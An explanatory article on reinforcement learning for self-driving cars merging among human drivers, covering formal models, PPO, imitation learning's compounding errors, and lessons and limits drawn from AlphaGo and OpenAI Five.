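# Reinforcement learning for driving in mixed traffic, and what carries over from game-playing AI

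## Driving among human drivers as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, its surroundings change, and a formula scores the outcome with a number called the reward. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. RL became famous through games, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat top professionals at Go and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2. Researchers have also applied it to cars that share the road with human drivers, a setting they call mixed traffic or mixed autonomy. Games and driving both involve a long series of decisions with delayed consequences. But in traffic, people make most of the other moves, and nobody has written down the rules they follow.

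### A merge onto a busy road

*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) simulates a car merging from an on-ramp onto a main road where traffic moves at about 5 m/s and some gaps are under 2 meters. The car can enter a gap that small only if a driver on the main road slows down for it. The paper's model illustrates what each RL term means on a road. The car with the trained controller is the host vehicle, which many papers call the ego vehicle.

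The *state* is everything that affects what happens next. Here it includes each car's distance to the merge point, speed and acceleration, and for each human-driven car a cooperation level c between 0 and 1 that sets how readily its driver yields. The *observation* is the part of the state the controller receives. It includes the host's own motion and the positions and speeds of four neighboring cars, if they are in range, but not the cooperation levels. The *action* is what the controller can do. Bouton and colleagues allow seven choices: five small changes in acceleration, a hard brake and a release of the brake. Their host follows a fixed path, so it does not choose how to steer. *Formulation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Architecture Toward Autonomous Driving for On-Ramp Merge* (2017) uses a more general pair of actions, acceleration and steering angle.

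The *transition* is the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state. It depends on physics and on how the other drivers behave. Over a time step Δt, a car with speed v and acceleration a changes position by vΔt + ½a(Δt)² and speed by aΔt. Bouton and colleagues model the other drivers with an extended version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for how a driver follows the car ahead. A driver with cooperation level c starts to treat the merging car as the car ahead if that car will reach the merge point in less than c times the driver's own arrival time. With c = 0.5, a driver six seconds from the merge point yields only to a merging car that will get there in under three seconds. The *reward* is +1 for reaching a point 50 meters past the merge and −1 for a collision.

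### Policy, return and value

A *policy*, written π, is the function from observation to action, or to a probability for each possible action. It is usually a neural network, and for this merge a very small one suffices, with two layers of 64 and 32 units. RL looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counted less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

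The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast future rewards lose weight. Bouton and colleagues use 0.95 per half-second step. The reward for reaching the goal is multiplied by 0.95²⁰, about 0.36, after ten seconds and by about 0.13 after twenty, so discounting alone gives the agent an incentive to reach the goal sooner.

The *value function* V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s] is the expected return from state s if the host follows the policy from there on. Q(s, a) is the expected return from s if the host first takes action a and then follows the policy. The *advantage* of that action, A = Q − V, is how much better it is than what the policy does on average.

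Values make different outcomes comparable, sometimes in ways a designer would not like. Suppose the host can either go now and clear the merge in ten seconds, with probability p of a crash at about that moment, or wait and clear it safely in twenty. Going now is worth 0.36 × (1 − 2p) and waiting is worth 0.13. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.32, so a policy that maximized this return perfectly would accept almost a one-in-three chance of a crash to save ten seconds. Such a stark choice may seldom come up in the simulation, but the arithmetic follows directly from the reward and the discount.

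Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used way of turning such estimates into a better policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, run the current policy in many parallel copies of the environment for a fixed number of steps. They then estimate the advantage of each action from the rewards that followed it and a learned value function. Gradient ascent raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the others. The danger is a step so large that it wrecks the policy, because the data describe only what happened under the old one. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probability and maximizes the average of

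min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), with ε around 0.2.

If the old policy braked half the time in some situation and braking had a positive advantage, raising that probability to 0.6 brings the ratio of new to old probability to 1.2, and raising it further does not increase the objective in that round. If an update has made a good action less likely, the objective falls by the full amount, so training can undo the mistake. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The same objective without the clip averaged −0.39, mostly because it failed badly on one task.

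### Three formal models of the same merge

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. The agent must see the full state, and the next state must depend only on the current state and action. The merge would be an MDP if the host could observe every driver's cooperation level. Bouton and colleagues trained an agent on such a version for comparison.

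Without the readout, the merge is a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), which adds a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. Two drivers with the same position and speed look identical to the host, though one will yield and the other will not. The host can keep a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states that it updates with each observation. Much RL work skips this step and treats the observation as the state, in effect solving an MDP that is not quite the real problem. Papers often call the problem an MDP, too. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) formulates city driving as an MDP whose state includes the map, the traffic lights, static objects and the positions, speeds and headings of other road users, but not their intentions.

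If the car behind the gap is also automated and learns at the same time, the scene becomes a *Markov game*, in which each of several agents has its own observation, action and reward, and the next state depends on all their actions together. The value of the host's squeeze into the gap then depends on the other car's policy, which keeps changing during training, so a squeeze that worked early on may fail later. The game is also *general-sum*, meaning that one car's gain need not be the other's loss, and both lose in a crash. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021) trains a version of this scene with automated cars on both the ramp and the main road. Each car observes its five nearest neighbors within 150 meters, and its reward is an average over itself and its neighbors, so a main-road car that slows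 down to open a gap also benefits when the other car merges successfully.

### Which part of the driving system RL trains

Engineers commonly build a driving system as a chain of modules. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns camera and lidar data into a list of objects and lanes, planning uses the output of prediction to choose what the car should do, and control operates the steering, throttle and brakes to do it. An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one network that maps sensor data to driving commands.

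Most of the RL work on traffic concerns planning. In both merging studies, the policy receives positions and speeds as numbers, and perception is assumed to be perfect. Chen and colleagues also leave out control. Their policy picks one of five maneuvers, such as "speed up" or "turn left", and a conventional controller produces the steering and throttle. Di and Shi (2020), in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*, instead describe RL controllers as end-to-end, and some of the systems they cite do learn from images, but they too locate the intelligence of an automated vehicle in motion planning. A planner's low crash rate with perfect inputs is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with a real camera.

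### How many vehicles learn, and what they know about each other

Di and Shi classify the field by how many automated vehicles (AVs) and human-driven vehicles (HVs) take part. For RL, the most studied class is one AV among many HVs. The merge with a single trained host belongs here, and human drivers are part of the environment. Chen and colleagues' ramp belongs to the class with several AVs among many HVs, which Di and Shi count among the hardest to model because so many kinds of interaction occur at once. The all-automated class is easier in one respect, because a designer who controls every vehicle can treat traffic as a known system and optimize it directly. Di and Shi also cover the case of one AV facing one HV, where game theory is still tractable. With more players the equations grow too large to solve, which is their main explanation for why researchers turn to RL.

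Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, credit Di and Shi with the first survey to bridge transportation engineering and AI on this subject, and note that it predates recent learned simulators. Its classification is less dated than its list of methods.

Two training frameworks correspond to these classes. In Di and Shi's single-agent framework, one controllable AV perceives the traffic, acts, receives a reward and adjusts its policy, while human drivers and any uncontrolled AVs are part of the environment. The formal model is an MDP or POMDP. In the multi-agent framework, several AVs decide simultaneously, and the model is a Markov game. The AVs may learn independently, each using only its own observations, or jointly by sharing information.

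Rahmani and colleagues defend the single-agent framework on the ground that a real vehicle has no access to other drivers' goals and must act on partial observations, as a single-agent policy does in training. This argument supports the framework's account of what the host vehicle knows, but it doesn't establish whether the simulated drivers around it respond as people would.

The defense covers what the host knows. It leaves open whether the simulated drivers around the host respond as people would.

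Researchers also disagree about whether to assume that vehicles communicate, and Di and Shi trace this to their different research questions. Transportation researchers study how automation affects congestion, delay and emissions across a whole road. They tend to study partially automated cars (Levels 2 and 3 on the industry's scale, where a human supervises or stands ready to take over) that drive in platoons and exchange data by radio with each other (V2V) or with roadside equipment (V2I). With this communication, every vehicle is assumed to know the full traffic state, so an MDP is a fair model. Robotics researchers study how one vehicle should drive. They assume a Level 5 car, which drives itself everywhere, and give it only its own cameras and lidar, so they need a POMDP.

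Neither assumption fits a road full of human drivers well. Cars without radios transmit nothing, and Di and Shi acknowledge that even complete data on a car's motion would not reveal what its driver intends to do. Radio can bring the merge closer to an MDP, but the cooperation levels stay hidden.

### Copying human drivers instead

The main alternative to RL is *behavior cloning*, which trains a network to copy recorded drivers. From N recorded pairs of a situation sᵢ and the human's action aᵢ, training minimizes

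L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the network's action lies from the human's. This needs no simulator and no reward, and nothing crashes during training. Di and Shi list its costs: it takes a great deal of expert data, it teaches only what the data contain, and a copy cannot outperform its model.

A more serious problem is that the network learns from situations human drivers get into but has to handle the ones its own driving leads to. Di and Shi give the example of a car that drifts from the center of its lane. Human drivers seldom drift far, so the recordings contain few examples of how to correct it. A network that drifts slightly therefore reaches a situation it has rarely seen in training, makes a worse choice there, and continues off the road.

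*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calculates how imitation errors add up over a drive. If a policy trained to imitate a driver errs with probability ε at each of T steps, its first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the car never recovers, that error leads to T − t + 1 bad steps. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the average is about 4.9 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only one step. Doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the average without recovery. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general worst case as T²ε.

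Ross and colleagues showed the effect with a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Training on more laps from the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all alike and none included a recovery. In their remedy, DAgger, the learner drives, the expert gives the right action for the situations the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart stopped falling off.

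DAgger's guarantee that total cost grows in proportion to T holds only if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. An expert driver could do so after a drift within the lane, but not after a merge into a gap that has already closed. For problems with unrecoverable mistakes, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm avoids quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can query the expert.

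Continuous actions such as steering can make matters worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator can build up errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system itself damps out disturbances. They prove this for specially constructed problems, so it does not follow that every cloned driver fails this way. They also get around the problem with networks that commit to several actions at a time, networks that sample from a richer distribution of actions, or expert data that cover a wide range of situations. Ordinary driving records offer little of that range because they contain few drifts and near misses.

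RL avoids this mismatch because the policy trains on the situations its own actions produce. To measure the benefit, Canevaro and colleagues trained the same small network with behavior cloning and with RL, then tested both versions on nuPlan val14, a simulated driving test built from recorded city traffic and scored from 0 to 100. When the surrounding cars reacted to the network's car, the behavior-cloned version scored 32.36 and the RL-trained version 86.51. When they only replayed their recorded movements, the scores were 53.64 and 90.38.

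That gap is measured against a bare cloned baseline. The best planner trained by imitation, which had a more elaborate design, reached 83.31 in reactive traffic and 90.43 in replayed traffic, so the advantage over strong imitation is about three points in one test and nothing in the other. The experiment is evidence for training a policy on the consequences of its own mistakes. It is much weaker evidence for learning to drive without human examples, because the reward was closeness to the recorded human's path and speed. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in cloned policies when the car ahead brakes, because the data had too few of the moments before a stop for the network to learn to slow down.

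The drawback of RL is that it needs a simulator. Bouton and colleagues' merging policy learned from three million examples in about 40 minutes. Many of them were presumably collisions, and no one could gather those on a real ramp. Every driver the policy met followed the cooperation formula, which the formula's designers concede may not describe precisely how people behave. Rahmani and colleagues point out that a policy therefore becomes good at the traffic it trained in, and that the difference from real traffic can stay hidden as long as tests only compare the policy's path with a recording.

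## How game-playing systems succeeded, and which of their conditions traffic lacks

Go programs practiced on the same game they later played, so they faced no gap between simulation and reality. The famous game-playing systems had several advantages of this kind, most of which are clear only from the details of their training.

### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences, too many for any computer to search. Silver, Huang and colleagues made the search manageable with two kinds of neural network in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). A policy network proposes promising moves, so the search can ignore most of the 250. A value network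 estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't have to play every sequence to the end.

The DeepMind team began with behavior cloning, training a 13-layer network to predict the human's next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an online server. It was right 57% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier program. They also trained a much cruder predictor for speed. It was right only 24% of the time but took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds.

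The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a copy of the cloned network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was zero until the last move, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made the moves from won games more probable and those from lost games less so. After a day of training and about 1.3 million games, the network beat the cloned one more than 80% of the time.

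The team first trained the value network on the human games, and it memorized them, with an error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same winner, so a few hundred positions from one game carry little more information than a single position. The team then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

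During a match, AlphaGo combines these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many continuations from the current board, and at each step of a simulation it picks the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, P is the probability the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore tries moves with a high P early and returns to moves that turn out well. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, AlphaGo scores it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game that the crude predictor plays to the end. It then updates Q for every move on the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most.

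AlphaGo relied on human games as well as reinforcement learning. Its search worked better with a policy network trained to imitate human moves than with the stronger version trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people consider a wider range of good moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Self-play contributed through the value network.

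AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, which had shorter time limits. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used a single network that takes the stones on the board and returns both move probabilities p and a value v. It started from random weights and improved in a loop. The best network so far played against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The search produced its own move probabilities π, usually better than the network's p, and the game produced a winner z, recorded as +1 or −1. Training then minimized

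(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

which pulls v toward the actual winner and p toward the search's choice. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search supplies better targets. As a safeguard, each new version had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it took over generating games.

After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

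Much of this strength came from the search. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network chose moves alone, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The search works because the program was given the complete rules and can compute exactly which board follows from each move. A merging car that looked ahead in the same way would have to compute how the driver behind the gap will respond to the merge.

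The team also trained an identical network to imitate human experts. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network but lost to the self-taught player, which overtook it within 24 hours of training. The team suggested that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play, which in Go disadvantages only the opponent.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 looks more like traffic. Two teams of five players, each controlling one character or "hero", try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. The game runs in real time for about 45 minutes. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the system, OpenAI Five, acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per game. At each decision, a hero received around 16,000 numbers describing the game and had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible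 actions. The numbers came directly from the game's software, so OpenAI Five, like the merging policies in the previous section, never had to recognize anything in an image.

The policy also never saw the whole map, because each team sees only the area around its own units. It therefore included a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, so that a hero's actions could depend on what it had seen earlier. This memory layer had 4,096 units and accounted for 84% of the policy's 159 million parameters. Five copies of the same policy controlled the five heroes.

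The training algorithm was PPO. Thousands of processors ran games in parallel and sent back about 30 seconds of play at a time. Other machines computed updates from batches of one to three million time steps and returned new weights about once a minute. In experiments, PPO learned significantly more slowly when its data came from weights only about eight versions old, a delay of a few minutes in a run of many months. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning.

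The policy played its latest self in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%. Berner and colleagues added the older versions to prevent what they call strategy collapse, in which a policy learns to beat its most recent self and forgets how to play against other opponents. Each older version had a score that fell when the current policy beat it, so the policy more often played the versions it still struggled to beat.

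The goal was to win, but a single win-or-loss signal after 20,000 decisions gives little guidance about which decisions mattered. The researchers therefore wrote a reward with many parts, including 5 for winning, −1 for the death of one's own hero, and 0.006 for each unit of gold. They subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss. They also blended each hero's own reward with the team average, raising the team's share from 30% to 100%. Chen and colleagues' ramp-merging reward similarly averages over neighboring cars.

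On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. It had lost both games at a tournament the previous August, and OpenAI (2019) credits the turnaround to eight times more training computation. By the OG match, it had played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games over four days, although 3,140 of those wins came from humans abandoning the game.

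OpenAI Five won in a reduced version of Dota 2, with only 17 of the 117 heroes and none of the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought its items and chose which abilities to upgrade. Both teams played under the same restrictions, so the win over OG is no less impressive. But the game let the designers remove parts of the problem they did not want to deal with. On a public road, designers can do this only by restricting where and when the car drives.

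### The conditions, checked against traffic

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games (where one side's gain is the other's loss) with no hidden information. Berner and colleagues hypothesize that their method can solve any zero-sum, two-team environment that can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Merging traffic is not zero-sum, so it falls outside both descriptions.

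| Condition | Go | Dota 2 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator identical to the real thing | Yes | Yes, the game's own engine | No; the physics is close, the drivers are a guess |
| Reward fixed by the rules | Yes, win or lose | Partly; the rules decide the winner, OpenAI wrote the rest | No; designers choose and weigh the goals |
| Harmless failure | Yes | Yes | Only in simulation |
| Cheap experience | Yes, 4.9 million games in three days | Yes, about 45,000 years of play in ten months | Only in simulation |
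| Zero-sum play | Yes | Yes between teams, no within a team | No; both sides lose in a crash |
| Everything visible | Yes | No | No |

Hidden information alone can't explain the difference between traffic and games, because RL coped with it in StarCraft and Dota 2. The last row is there because people often mistakenly explain the difference by saying that games are fully observed, which is true of Go but not of those two. *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (Tang, 2020), which trains merging cars against copies of themselves, draws roughly this contrast, with Go and StarCraft among its examples. The more specific problem is that drivers hide their intentions and temperaments, and nobody has a game engine that generates those in the right proportions.

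The simulator matters most because it lets a system fail harmlessly and gather experience easily. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, but a car that began with random steering on a real road would soon crash. Di and Shi turn to AI methods because they consider experiments in natural traffic costly and highly risky. OpenAI concedes that the amount of experience its methods need can be impractical to gather outside a simulation. In simulation, driving experience is about as easy to generate as game experience, and recent simulators such as Gigaflow produce it on a comparable scale. But this doesn't ensure that the simulated drivers are realistic. OpenAI had a faithful engine and still had to adapt when the publisher updated Dota 2, moving its policy to a new version eight days before the match against OG. It could do this because each update arrived as software, which is not true of changes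 in how people drive.

Failures are also useful after training. The public games were a search for weaknesses, and 29 teams found a way to win, 42 times in all. That is about one loss in 173 games, which is an excellent record for a game but would be terrible for merging onto a highway. In a similar open trial on the road, each weakness would be found through a crash or a near miss.

Dota 2's reward is closer to a driving reward than Go's is, because OpenAI wrote most of it by hand from team members' knowledge of the game. OpenAI found that its initial choices worked fairly well. In a small experiment without the intermediate rewards, the policy still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, but far more slowly. Unlike driving, Dota 2 also has a winner, so the team could check the reward against the win rate. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the trained parameters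 to zero raised the policy's win rate to about 55% against the unmodified version, while the hand-written reward stayed about the same. A driving reward that trades speed against collision risk has no equivalent check. Crash counts come closest, but crashes are rare, and a car can avoid them by never merging.

Traffic is the easier problem in some respects. Bouton and colleagues' merging car chose among seven actions rather than thousands. Its planning horizon was also shorter. Berner and colleagues measure the horizon as the time step divided by (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Bouton's half-second steps and γ of 0.95 give 10 seconds, while OpenAI Five trained with horizons of up to 14 minutes. The methods that won at Dota 2 should therefore have been more than enough for driving if long plans and many options were its only difficulties.

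### Why copies could stand in for human opponents

The "identical simulator" in these games reproduced the board or the map exactly, but it contained no human players. AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five trained against themselves and then played people whose style they had never encountered. A driving policy seems to face the same problem on a real road. The games had a way around this problem because they are zero-sum, as the table shows.

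In a small game, one player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the number in that cell.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −2 | −1 | 5 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. A against X is one, because the row player would get no more from B and less from C, while the column player would do no better with Y and would lose 3 with Z. B against Y is another. If one program learned the first equilibrium and another learned the second, the result when they meet is 0, whether they play A against Y or B against X. Each program gets the same payoff as in the equilibrium it learned, although neither has faced the other's strategy before.

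This holds in every two-player zero-sum game. Let U(a, b) be the row player's payoff, and let (a, b) and (a′, b′) be two equilibria. Since a is a best reply to b, U(a, b) ≥ U(a′, b). Since b′ is the column player's best reply to a′, U(a′, b) ≥ U(a′, b′). Repeating these steps from the other equilibrium gives U(a′, b′) ≥ U(a, b′) ≥ U(a, b). The combined chain begins and ends with U(a, b), so all four payoffs are equal, and any mixture of the two equilibria is also an equilibrium.

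Equilibrium play is also safe. A player who chooses A receives at least 0 whatever the opponent does, and more if the opponent blunders into Z. C would have won 5 against Z, so A is not the best way to exploit a weak player, but playing it requires no knowledge of the opponent. If self-play finds an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which one, or that no human took part. Every position in a game like Go has a unique optimal value, as Silver and colleagues point out in the first AlphaGo paper, so training has one correct value to approach for each position.

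Self-play does not automatically reach an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always adapts to its latest opponent can cycle forever, which is why training mixes in older opponents. OpenAI Five did not reach an equilibrium either. In a game with nearly equal sides, an equilibrium strategy should win about half its games or more against any opponent. But when the team later trained a second agent from scratch for two months in the final version of the environment, it won more than 98% of its games against the version of OpenAI Five that had defeated OG. So the theory explains why training against copies moves an agent in a useful direction, and the victories over people came from moving far enough in that direction, while still well short of an equilibrium.

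### A merge with two right answers

A main-road car and a ramp car reach the same gap, and each chooses at the same moment whether to go or yield. The first number is the main-road car's payoff.

| | Ramp car goes | Ramp car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road car goes | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| Main-road car yields | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two outcomes are stable. If the main-road car goes and the ramp car yields, neither car gains by changing its choice alone, because the main-road car's payoff would drop from 2 to 0 and the ramp car's from 1 to −10. The reverse arrangement is stable for the same reasons. Either convention works as long as everyone follows the same one.

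In self-play, it is mostly luck which car learns to go and which learns to yield. If both cars begin by going half the time, going earns an average of −4 and yielding earns 0.5, so both learn to yield more. Going becomes the better choice for a car only when the other goes less than 2/13 of the time, about 15%. Random variation in training will take one car below that rate first. The other then has a reason to go more often, which gives the first a stronger reason to yield, until one consistently goes and the other yields.

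Two training runs might settle on different policies, one on "main road first" and the other on "ramp first". Within its own run, each policy earns an average of 1.5 across the two roles, and nothing in the training record looks wrong. But if the main-road car comes from the first run and the ramp car from the second, both go and they crash. With the runs reversed, both yield and the merge stalls. These two outcomes average −5. Swapping halves of two equilibria was harmless in the zero-sum game, but here it leads to about the worst possible result.

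Playing safe doesn't solve the problem either, as it would in a zero-sum game. Always yielding guarantees a payoff of at least 0, but two cars that always yield never merge. The car needs a good estimate of how likely the other driver is to yield. If the ramp car yields with probability p, the main-road car earns 12p − 10 by going and 1 − p by yielding, so it should go only when p is above 11/13, about 85%. A policy trained only with copies of itself in the first run behaves as if p were 1, because the ramp car always yielded in that run.

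Real merges are more forgiving than this. Drivers see each other slow down or speed up and have a few seconds to adjust. Traffic law also settles many priorities in advance, and a designer can put those laws into the simulator. But drivers still need a convention to interpret each other's adjustments. A driver who eases off the accelerator may be offering the gap or looking for an exit.

### Self-play with human partners

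Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested the problem with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks make onion soup in a shared kitchen for a common score. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with human partners. The team then recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and trained a new agent with that model as its partner. This agent did better with real people than the self-play agents had, even though the model imitated human play only crudely.

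Their explanation rests on the same asymmetry. In a zero-sum game, a self-trained agent gains when its opponent plays worse than it expects. In a cooperative game, its plan relies on the partner doing the right thing at the right moment, and fails when the partner doesn't. Merging lies between the two, since each driver would prefer to go first but both want to avoid a crash, which is the worst outcome for either. The kitchen is also a milder test than merging, because two cooks who block each other lose only a few seconds.

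OpenAI Five is a partial counterexample. It trained with copies of its policy controlling every hero, yet it could play on a team with humans without further training. OpenAI had expected this to require dedicated work and was surprised at how well it went. The evidence is thin, mostly an exhibition match and testers' reports that they felt supported, and it doesn't include a measurement of how much worse a team plays when a human replaces a copy. One of the players, the commentator Sheever, was touched when a bot's hero died backing her up in a move that turned out to be a mistake. One would expect this behavior from a policy whose teammates had always been as good as itself.

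*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) studies how an agent trained in simulation can learn the conventions of a group it must later join. When several conventions are possible, ordinary multi-agent training tends to find one that earns high reward in training but fails with the group. Lerer and Peysakhovich add a small sample of the group's observed behavior to the training objective, so that the agent is rewarded both for good outcomes and for matching what the group does. In three test environments, including a simple traffic game, this greatly raised the chance of learning the group's convention, even in a case where standard training very rarely found it.

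The sample can be small because it only has to steer training toward one of several solutions that self-play could have found by itself, not teach the agent how to drive. This is encouraging for merging cars, since recordings of human traffic are plentiful. But the recordings have to come from drivers like those the car will meet. A sample from a city where merging cars push in would steer the policy toward the wrong convention for a city where they wait.

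## What the host vehicle cannot observe and how a policy copes

A policy that has learned the local merging convention still has to predict what the particular driver behind the gap will do. The host vehicle cannot observe that driver's willingness to yield or a cyclist behind a parked van, but it can bring the cyclist into view by rolling forward a few meters.

### What is missing from the observation

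The most obvious gap is occlusion, where one object blocks the view of another. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a car can appear suddenly at an intersection with a blocked view, with no earlier observations from which to predict its path. Limited range has the same effect. If a policy receives data only on cars within 50 meters, it cannot observe a car 60 meters away, even with a clear line of sight.

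Sensors also make errors. The measured position of a car may be slightly off, or the software may misread a traffic light.

A policy can estimate another car's acceleration from two snapshots of its speed, but not from one, by dividing the change in speed by the time between them. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s². After 0.3 seconds it is 1.8 m/s slower, while the gap has shrunk by only 27 centimeters. A policy that acts every 0.3 seconds on speeds alone detects the braking one step late. Controllers for connected cars can avoid this delay by using other cars' acceleration, which Di and Shi list among the usual inputs.

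A driver's goals, intentions and temperament can only be inferred from how the car moves. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which learning can reduce, from aleatory uncertainty, which it cannot. They count uncertainty about a driver's temperament as epistemic, because a few seconds of watching can narrow it down. The small random variations in how hard the same driver presses the accelerator are aleatory.

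### Exact positions still leave intentions hidden

*The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses a simulation to isolate the last problem. The host vehicle receives the exact position and speed of every nearby car, with no occlusion. It lacks only the personal settings that each simulated driver uses in two standard formulas, IDM for following and MOBIL for changing lanes. A timid driver wants to travel at 27.8 m/s and stay two seconds behind the car ahead. An aggressive driver wants to travel at 38.9 m/s and stay one second behind, and gives no weight to slowing other people down when changing lanes.

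Suppose the host and a car in the next lane both travel at 25 m/s, and the host moves into that lane 30 meters ahead of the car. Under the IDM with these settings, the timid driver brakes at about 2.3 m/s², while the aggressive driver accelerates at about 0.3 m/s². Even a perfect sensor would not have distinguished the two drivers before the lane change.

### Updating a belief

The host can keep a belief over what it cannot observe. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it computes a new belief b′ from the old one:

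b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, using the transition probabilities T. The factor Z is the probability of the observation in each state, so it gives more weight to states that fit what the host observed. The symbol ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1. If the hidden fact, such as whether a certain driver will yield, does not change, no sum is needed and the formula becomes Bayes' rule.

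Suppose that half of all drivers yield at a certain merge. A driver who will yield slows in a given time step with probability 0.8, and one who won't yield slows with probability 0.2, perhaps for some other reason. After the host observes the car slowing once, the belief that it will yield is

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80.

Each further observation of the driver slowing multiplies the odds of yielding by four. Suppose going earns a reward of 1 if the driver yields and −20 if not, while waiting earns 0. If the host vehicle believes the driver will yield with probability p, the expected reward for going is p − 20(1 − p) = 21p − 20, which is positive only when p is above 20/21, or about 0.952.

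| Times the car was seen slowing | Odds that it will yield | Belief | Value of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | −9.5 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 | +0.68 |

The host should therefore go only after the third observation. An observation of the car holding its speed would divide the odds by four, cancelling one of the others.

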